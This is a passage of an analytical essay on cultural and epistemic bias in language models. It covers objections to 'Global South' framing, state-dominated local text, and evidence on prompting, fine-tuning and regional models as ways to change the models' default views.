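Grouping Brazil, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as "the Global South" can hide important differences between them. Zaman and Garimella's model misread Pakistanis about twice as often as Nigerians. In the citation audit of ten African countries, Kenya alone supplied about half of the few local sources. A developer who promised more text from "the Global South" could keep that promise by adding Brazilian newspapers, without improving how the model covers Darfur.

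Mohamed and colleagues anticipate the objection. They warn that careless use of their theory reduces real lives to "West and the rest", and they list "speaking for the oppressed" among the pitfalls. They argue that coloniality describes a relationship rather than a shared culture, between a metropole, where people set the standards, and a periphery, where people have to live by them. This relationship can exist inside a rich country, as when New Zealand's government first aimed a child-welfare algorithm at Māori families, and a technology company can also be a metropole.

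This defence preserves the theory but weakens the case for its geographical label. If the pattern can appear in New Zealand and be absent from some exchanges between Lagos and London, then a country's location is a poor substitute for finding out who set the standard in a given case. The objection leaves claims about particular languages, countries and groups intact, but it undermines most claims about "Southern knowledge" as a single thing.

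### Can a statistical model wrong a speaker?

*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes computer scientists who answer complaints about prejudice with the slogan "Algorithms Cannot Be Biased". They don't deny the documented cases, but argue that an algorithm is a mathematical object and so can't hold a prejudice. Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice appears to support them, because it requires something ethically bad in the hearer's judgement, which rules out innocent mistakes. In her example, a philosopher underrates a colleague after a careless web search but does the colleague no testimonial injustice. A model that discounts a Sudanese committee because of word statistics seems to make a similar mistake.

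One reply is that people are to blame. Fricker holds that testimonial injustice is never deliberate but that prejudiced thinking is almost always culpable to some degree. Kay and colleagues add that developers can keep misunderstanding a group after its members have explained the problem. If a company knows from published audits that its product leaves out certain people and does not fix it, the company can no longer claim to be innocent.

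Another reply is that some injustice has no culprit. Fricker takes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A court uses a list of expert witnesses that nobody has updated for years, so it keeps calling the same white men and never hears from qualified people who would be on a current list. Nobody intended the exclusion, but Fricker is willing to call it structural testimonial injustice. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) similarly argues that an algorithm can be structurally unjust if it privileges colonisers' perspectives. *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* also traces the injustice of AI to structural causes.

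The court's list is a good match for an assistant that never names a Sudanese organisation, but less so for one that reads the organisation's report and disbelieves it. Fricker says that structural cases must occur before anyone speaks, because once a speaker gets a hearing, the hearer's prejudice matters. The original question about the model therefore returns when the assistant has read the report. Anderson's example also assumes that the missing experts were qualified, so the critics still have to answer the objection about reliability. Fricker doesn't want the narrower, discriminatory sense of the term to spread to all "systemic riggings of the epistemic economy", but some of the critics use it in roughly that way.

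Whether "testimonial injustice" is the right name matters for assigning blame and perhaps for law, but it may matter much less for deciding whether to fix the product. If a model's answers leave out accurate reports from people who are going hungry, the harm to them and to readers is the same whether or not the model can be prejudiced.

### Whose local text?

The objection with the most practical consequences is that text from a country need not come from the people the critics want to hear, because writing takes education and publishing takes money or permission. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025) gives the example of Bengali. When the printing press came to Bengal, the dialect of influential upper-caste Hindu landlords in the west became the standard, and people came to associate the eastern dialect with farmers,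 refugees, Muslims and lower castes. A developer who collects more "standard" Bengali today therefore favours one group of Bengalis over another, even if no Western institution is involved in the collection.

Governments can dominate local text more thoroughly than landlords can. Waight and colleagues found that the less press freedom a country has, the more often commercial models describe its leaders and institutions more favourably in the local language than in English. Increasing representation (how much of the text comes from a country's people) can therefore reduce independence (how much of it the government neither writes nor selects).

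Some invented numbers make this easier to see. A corpus has 1,000 pages about a civil war. To improve its local coverage, the developer adds 450 pages in the local language, but the government has closed most independent newspapers and produces 80% of what is available:

| Source of pages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 950 (95%) | 950 (66%) |
| Independent local | 30 (3%) | 120 (8%) |
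| Government | 20 (2%) | 380 (26%) |

Local pages have gone from 5% of the total to 34%, which would look like a great success in an audit that counted countries of origin. Independent local writing has also increased, but it used to outnumber the government's pages by three to two, and now there are more than three government pages for every independent one. A model that learns from frequency and consistent wording is likely to treat the government's account as the local view.

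The airstrikes may be a real example of the problem. More Turkish text would represent Turkish speakers better, but it might well lower the death toll that a model gives for strikes on Kurdish fighters, while more Kurmanji text might raise it. Both would count as adding "local" text from the same country. The lower figure need not come from the state, since newspapers anywhere may be slow to report deaths that their own country's forces caused.

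Birhane's essay contains evidence for this objection, although it uses that evidence to argue against imported technology. Kenya's government planned a national biometric identity system that risked excluding minorities who have long struggled to get documents. The surveillance company Vumacam was expanding across South Africa with software that flagged mostly Black people, often manual labourers, as behaving unusually. African institutions were running or planning both systems, but being local did not make those institutions answerable to the people affected.

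Defenders of local text can fairly reply that English-language text about Sudan isn't independent merely because Sudan's government didn't write it. Foreign ministries have interests in the war, and foreign reporters often depend on officials and aid agencies for access. Exiles and residents' groups also still write despite censorship at home. A developer could look for their work and choose publishers for their independence, instead of taking whatever text is most common in the language.

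It would then be hard to decide which outlets are independent. Radio Free Asia's Uyghur reporting competes with Beijing's, but the US government funds it. Exile newspapers often need foreign donors. A grader who disqualified every government-backed outlet could be left with almost nothing in some languages, and one who made exceptions for friendly governments would bring back the bias the critics objected to.

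The conflict isn't equally serious for every question. A state newspaper can be a good source of Hausa vocabulary, football results and wedding customs, and leaving it out would make a model worse at the language for little benefit. When the question is who blocked the food convoys, independence should come first, even if that means relying on fewer local pages. The answer should still include the government's position, attributed to the government. A raw mix of web pages doesn't make that distinction unless developers attach the source to each page, and even then the model may not use it.

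### What the proposed remedies would change

The critics ask for several things that sound alike and would act at different points.

| Remedy | Who proposes or tests it | What it would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community data trusts | Khanna and Li | Who permits the use of a language's text, and who earns from it | How a model weighs the text it gets |
| Keyboards, spelling standards and other language tools | Khanna and Li | How much people can write online | Who controls the local press |
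| Local programs and databases | Birhane | What gets built, and for whom | Foreign assistants that ignore them |
| Development together with the communities affected | Mohamed and colleagues | Who defines the problem and judges the result | Text already in the corpus |
| Regional models | Das and colleagues | The mix of text and the default dialect | Divisions within the region |
| Critical teaching about AI at universities | *Insidious by Design* | How readers treat an answer | The answer |

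A data trust would let speakers govern how companies collect, use and pay for their language. That answers Birhane's complaint about raw material, but it could work against representation. If a trust refuses a company's terms, the company's model learns nothing from the trust's text, and the language stays as scarce in its training data as before. The reputable publishers that block AI crawlers face the same choice. Refusing may still be right, since the trust could offer the text to a local developer instead. But consent and visibility are separate goals, and Khanna and Li pursue both without saying what should happen when they conflict.

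Local staff and local models shouldn't be expected to produce neutrality either. Das and colleagues trained 38 small programs to judge whether Bengali text was positive or negative, using 19 datasets and two older language models. About 61% of the programs scored Muslim identities more favourably than Hindu ones, and 24% did the reverse. Most of the people who built the datasets were Muslim, male and Bangladeshi, but the study found no statistically significant link between the developers' backgrounds and the biases. With only 19 datasets, it could easily have missed a modest link. The model trained specifically for Bengali generally gave less biased results than the multilingual one, though no dataset was free of bias. Hiring from the region may be fair and may help a team notice mistakes, but on this evidence a team's membership doesn't predict what its model will favour.

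A version of Birhane's local databases would probably be the quickest way to help the user who asks about Sudan. Sudanese groups could publish dated reports in Arabic and English that search engines can index, and an assistant could find them without retraining. Outsiders could also check old reports against what later came to light, which would help residents' committees build the track record they now lack. The archive would need money, protection for the people who file the reports, and editors whom neither the ministry nor an armed group could replace.

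## Whether instructions or further training change the defaults

A user can change one answer by adding an instruction to the question, but the default returns when the user leaves the instruction out. A company can change the default for everyone who uses its product by putting the same instruction in the system prompt, but changing the model itself requires further training.

### Asking for fairness, or stating an aim

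In one condition of their AllSides test, Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any particular news source. The instruction hardly reduced the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles, and sometimes strengthened it.

Instructions to prioritise price or delivery time worked better in their Amazon test. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt gave priority to price. That increase closed about 42% of the gap between the model's unguided choices and always choosing the cheapest seller (21.6 of 51.6 points). When the prompt gave priority to delivery time, the model chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%, and price had less effect on its choices.

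Khan and colleagues argue that the two results are consistent because models more readily pursue a goal, as the price instruction asked, than ignore a preference they already have, as the news instruction asked. This is plausible, but the tests also differ in other ways. Prices are numbers in the prompt, so a model can compare them directly. Most Amazon sellers are obscure, so the models had no strong preference to override. The news prompt also still asked for the article with the best journalistic standards, and an outlet's name is evidence of its standards, so the models had to disregard relevant information.

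Swapping the instructions would distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could tell a model to ignore price when choosing a seller, and to prefer the article with the most named witnesses when choosing news. If Khan and colleagues are right, the price instruction should now fail and the news instruction should work.

Schuster and colleagues tested an instruction that told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let simple repetition influence them. The models moved back towards the government agency's answer. They appropriately moved further when the competing answer was backed only by a duplicated table than when it was backed by two different users. In most cases, though, the instruction did not restore the ranking of sources that the models had shown without repetition.

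The six instructions that Pagan and colleagues gave to models choosing social media posts are a better test of stated aims, because the task stayed the same. The table shows how the share of Twitter/X posts on two subjects changed between the pool and the models' top tens, in percentage points:

| What the prompt asked for | News and social issues | Daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that would start a debate | +41.8 | −23.5 |
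| A ranking, with no aim stated | +35.4 | −23.6 |
| Posts that would get the most likes, shares and comments | +28.1 | −16.5 |
| The most informative posts | +18.8 | −20.6 |
| The most interesting posts for a general audience | −3.9 | −8.9 |
| Posts that would be most popular | −9.2 | +1.0 |

The political lean also changed with the instructions. Left-leaning authors gained 16.7 points when the models looked for posts that would start a debate, and lost 0.1 when they looked for popular ones. Right-leaning authors lost 12.4 points under the "informative" instruction but gained 3.6 under the one about likes and shares. One instruction almost entirely removed the left's advantage, so Pagan and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support their description of the lean as structurally resistant to prompting.

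Each aim had side effects. The instruction about likes and shares raised the toxicity of the chosen posts, while "informative" lowered it. Almost every combination of model and instruction still favoured polarising posts. Subject matter alone doesn't explain the political lean, because right-leaning authors lost 10.5 points under "interesting to a general audience", an instruction that did not favour news. The prompt with no aim produced one of the strongest leans, so an editor can't get a neutral selection by leaving out the aim.

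### Answering as someone from another country

Tao and colleagues tested what they call cultural prompting. They told each model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country, then put the ten questions behind the cultural map to it again. They measured the straight-line distance on the map between the model's position and the country's:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

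GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the model moved closer to 71% of the 107 countries and territories. GPT-4 moved closer to 78% of them and GPT-4 Turbo to 81%. In the best case, Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

The prompt also made some matches much worse. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland by default and 2.43 away when it answered as a Finn. Its default was so close to Finland that almost any change would have increased the distance, but a shift of that size suggests its answers caricatured Finns. The failure is clearer for Taiwan, where the distance was already 2.40 by default and grew to 3.94 with the prompt.

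In this study, cultural context in the prompt changed the answers, usually for the better, but the average error that remained was about as large as the distance between GPT-4o and Uruguay. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the study as finding Western values regardless of that context, which the result for Jordan contradicts.

Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five open models from 2024 and 2025. They also had a program search for a better instruction than "You are a citizen of X":

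1. A language model proposes many versions of the instruction.
2. The model under test answers the ten questions with each version, for about four fifths of the countries.
3. The program calculates the distances and keeps the version with the lowest average.
4. The researchers measure how well that version works on the remaining countries.

The table gives the average distances. The last column is for the best of the search methods, with gpt-oss 120B proposing the instructions.

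| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of X" | Instruction found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country helped every model, and the search improved on the simple sentence for four of the five. But the search optimised the same ten-question score that Eren and colleagues then reported. They concede that a smaller distance on the map does not necessarily mean better behaviour in a conversation or a summary.

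Part of the gain might not come from knowledge of the country named in the prompt. The models' default answers fall near the self-expression edge of the map, so a shift towards the middle would bring them closer to most countries, whichever one the prompt named. A control could measure how close the model's answers come to Jordan's when it is prompted to answer as a Peruvian. A general shift is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's near match with Jordan, but the averages are less conclusive.

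The effect of tone that Nguyen and Ahmad measured is another reason for caution. Tone shifted Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, far more than the average gain from cultural prompting, but shifted Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Tao and colleagues and Eren and colleagues both reduced this problem by averaging over several wordings, but a user who types one sentence gets the result of a single wording.

According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country only partly recovers that country's values, and the answers vary much less than those of real respondents. Even if the average answer were accurate, it would not show the country's range of opinion. An assistant answering as "a Sudanese person" would probably give just one of the many views Sudanese people hold.

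Yang and Menczer asked models how credible news sites are. Some answers to that question are better than others, so partisan roles raise a different problem here. In an earlier version of the study, which tested eight models, the ratings agreed less with experts' ratings the more a role tilted them towards either side. Averaging the ratings from a Democratic and a Republican role usually matched the experts more closely than using either role alone. Telling the model that it was an Independent worked best for four models, and averaging all three roles worked best for the other four, though the difference between the two methods was marginal. A product that adopted each user's politics would instead tell people on both sides that their own newspapers were the reliable ones.

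### The language of the question

Many people never state their country, but their language gives the model a clue. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested how well 32 models use it. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, and asked them in 12 languages without naming a country. For the 11 languages other than English, they calculated

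US bias = share of answers that include the American fact − share expected by coincidence

The second term is needed because some countries share the American fact. Indonesia, for instance, has the same drinking age as the United States. On average, 50% of answers included the American fact, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence, a bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

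The figure overstates how often a user would be misled. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one unasked. In another 6.5%, it replaced the local answer with the American one, which is the serious failure because a person in an emergency needs the number that works.

Post-trained models had a stronger American bias than their base versions. Mor-Lan and colleagues suspect that current training methods lose local detail in producing a generic assistant. Longer answers might explain some of the increase, because an assistant that lists several countries' rules has more chances to mention the American one.

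When countries share a language, answers in that language also favour the larger and richer ones. French answers over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Mali and the Congo. Spanish answers favoured Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras and Bolivia. The test did not include Arabic, but if the pattern holds there, the answer to an Arabic question that names no country would draw more on Egypt than on Sudan.

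Asking in the local language can still help with local facts. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and separated skill in a language from access to knowledge about a culture. The models were generally more proficient in English, but nearly all had better access to local knowledge in the local language. Lower proficiency can offset better access, so the benefit may not show up in a raw score. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) measured the benefit as accuracy in the original language minus accuracy in English, and found that Spanish helped more with questions about some Spanish-speaking countries than about others.

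The effect of language on advice is less predictable. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* gave models its personal dilemmas in English and in the local language, with and without a sentence such as "I am from India". When the prompt stated the country, switching to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points less individualistic on a five-point scale and Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice 0.14 points more individualistic. It had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's advice. Effects this small could be due to chance, especially since the study tested only three models and used other models to score the advice.

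Stating the user's country had a larger effect on all three. The study describes GPT-5.4's response as sycophancy, because the model adapts to what users say about themselves but not to the language they write in. That label seems unfair, because good advice about family or work may depend on knowing that someone lives in Lagos. The danger is that the model will treat the country as a full description of the person.

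The answers to some questions shouldn't depend on the language used. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* gave models the same information about a friend's mental health in English and in Chinese. In English, models judged the depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found the same difference in people. Culture may reasonably affect how someone talks about depression, but a bilingual user who gets two different assessments of the same symptoms can't rely on both.

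A user who wants to hear from Sudanese organisations could also ask for them. The evidence on such requests is indirect. McKenna and Tshuma acknowledge that models can discuss African thinkers on request. But when Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues asked models for junior professors, the models' answers fit the request much less often than when they asked for senior ones, so naming a less prominent group does not ensure that its members appear. In an assistant with web search, the request could change the search query, but it can't add missing pages to the index. A direct test would repeat the questions from the African citation index with one extra sentence asking for organisations based in the country, and then check whether the new citations support the answer.

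### What developers' rules leave to the model

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant to take an objective point of view by default, describe significant perspectives fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and remain sensitive to cultural and regional differences. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for balanced information on contested questions without false balance, and warns against flattening the world's diversity.

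These rules mostly state aims, the kind of instruction that worked better for Khan and colleagues. But a model must judge what is "reliable" or "balanced", and can't read it off a page as it can a price. To follow the rule about Sudan's hunger, the assistant must rely on its default views about whether the foreign ministry is reliable and whether the dispute over famine is genuine.

Yang and Menczer mention leaked system prompts that seem to tell search assistants to consider the quality and credibility of sources, and note that nobody outside the companies knows how the models apply this instruction. Audits of finished products can't isolate the effect of such a rule. Measuring it would require asking the same questions of two copies of one model, one trained with the rule and one without. Developers are best placed to run that comparison.

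### Training a model to discount repetition

Schuster and colleagues went beyond instructions and trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to stop treating repeated text as extra evidence. They used two copies of it, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that could change. The teacher saw two conflicting tables, each from a named source, and gave its probabilities for the two answers. The student saw the same tables, and also a version in which one of them appeared twice. Training pushed the student to give the teacher's original probabilities in both cases:

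loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The second term had the larger weight, so the repeated case was the main target.

The training examples named only newspapers and private individuals. The team then tested the student on government agencies and social media users, about entities it had not seen in training, with a prompt that also asked it to consider credibility. The table gives averages over seven training runs, in percentage points:

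| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The headline figures, a 79.2% cut in the effect of repetition with 72.5% of the original preference kept, come from the top row. The bottom row shows an equally large cut, but the preference nearly tripled. The credibility prompt may be responsible for that increase, since the figures combine its effect with that of the training. The increase could well be an improvement, because the original preference was so weak.

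The training may lead the model to discount a real second witness along with the duplicates. After training, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users who shared one table, and untrained models had nearly ignored the second user in the shared table. The trained model might then treat similarly worded reports of a roadblock from five residents of a town in Darfur much like one report copied five times. Schuster and colleagues say they do not know whether the method works in more realistic settings.

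The method also does not improve the model's judgment about whom to trust. The teacher is the original model, so the student learns to apply the same judgment more consistently. If the teacher trusted residents' committees too little, the student would too.

### Cultural data and regional models

Further training can change a model's conclusions, as Waight and colleagues showed with scripted Chinese news. Training on survey answers or local writing might similarly shift a model towards a different population. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on cultural data improved alignment, but point out that few people can afford it.

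Such data is scarce in the later stages of training. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes research that found a "cultural data funnel", in which explicit cultural content declines sharply from one stage to the next as data for specialised tasks replaces it. A model could learn about Sudanese customs in pretraining but get almost no practice using that knowledge as an assistant.

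Several governments and companies have responded by building regional or "sovereign" models. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India, including Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, with six global ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. It tested the models' values with the cultural map and 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. It tested their knowledge of customs with questions that people from each culture had written or checked, such as whether it is acceptable to eat with the left hand.

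The Indian models were no closer to Indian answers than the global ones. Some were further away than the global model they were built from. The average American respondent's answers were closer to Indian values than those of any Indian model. That last result may be partly due to how the answers are distributed, because real populations spread across the options while models tend to concentrate on one. This does not explain why the Indian models did no better than the global ones, which also tend to concentrate on one option.

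Prompts meant to bring out knowledge of India hardly helped in tests by Agarwal and colleagues, whereas prompting produced large gains on the cultural map. The results may differ because Agarwal and colleagues asked harder questions and mostly tested models with 24 billion parameters or fewer. A prompt that shifts a model's average on ten survey items may do little to bring out knowledge of Indian etiquette.

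The researchers also had 115 Indians write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and draft an email asking for leave, with suggestions from either an Indian or a global model. Suggestions from both kinds of model made the writing more Western or more exotic. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of culturally grounded text, especially in pretraining. Their tests on customs were small, with 46 and 29 questions about India, so the results on values and the writing study are stronger evidence.

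*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) had people rate answers to questions about their own cultures. GPT-4o did as well as or better than the sovereign models. On Norwegian questions, it scored a perfect 5.0 for cultural alignment, while Nordic-Llama3-8B, a model fine-tuned for the region, scored 1.8. Thai speakers found a Thai-tuned model, also with 8 billion parameters, repetitive and often irrelevant, so these regional models had no advantage in fluency either. But a model of that size would do worse than GPT-4o at most tasks. The Indian results are more telling because they make the fair comparison, between a regional model and the global model it was built from.

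An independently built model may differ more in its judgements. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, compared ChatGPT with ErnieBot, from the Chinese company Baidu, and found distinct cultural outlooks. Country of origin is still an unreliable guide to a model's outlook. *Faithful or evasive?* cites a cross-cultural evaluation in which Chinese and American models grouped more by how their developers had aligned them than by country. DeepSeek's answers about China are consistent with that finding.

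There is little evidence for the Arab world. Nguyen and Ahmad included AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, but it gave no answer to the question on national pride, so they could not place it on the map. The evaluations of regional models measured values, customs and writing, but did not test whether an Indian model rates Indian newspapers as more reliable than a global model does, or quotes more Indians.

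### Who chooses the new default

Every remedy that works needs a target, which somebody has to choose. Eren and colleagues used each country's average survey answer as the target when they searched for better instructions. In the personal dilemmas, the models' advice differed most from local opinion on women's careers after marriage, where it was 1.85 points more individualistic than predicted from the surveys. A developer who closed that gap would have the assistant lean towards telling an Indian woman to put her husband's family first, because the average respondent thinks she should. She may have turned to an assistant precisely because the people around her already say that. But a developer who leaves the gap open is also favouring one view, usually without saying so.

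Schuster and colleagues decline to say which sources a model should trust because, they argue, no ranking is right in every context. Anyone who does choose a ranking could use their method. A ministry that commissioned a sovereign model could use a teacher model that favours the ministry's claims, and the student model would learn to keep favouring them however many residents disagreed. The method has no safeguard against this, so any safeguard has to come from outsiders who can test the finished model.

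Khan and colleagues suggest giving users controls over which sources an assistant favours. Such controls allow for differences of judgement, and may be the best answer for matters of taste or politics. They work less well where one source is more accurate than another, as the partisan ratings showed. They also help only users who know there is a choice to make.

Published product rules could address part of this. A company could state, for instance, that answers about a humanitarian crisis will name at least one source from the affected country when the search finds a relevant one, and attribute government claims to the government. An outsider with access to the search results could check each answer against that rule, but not against an instruction to "be balanced". People in Sudan could also object to the rule, which they can't do with a preference that nobody has written down.
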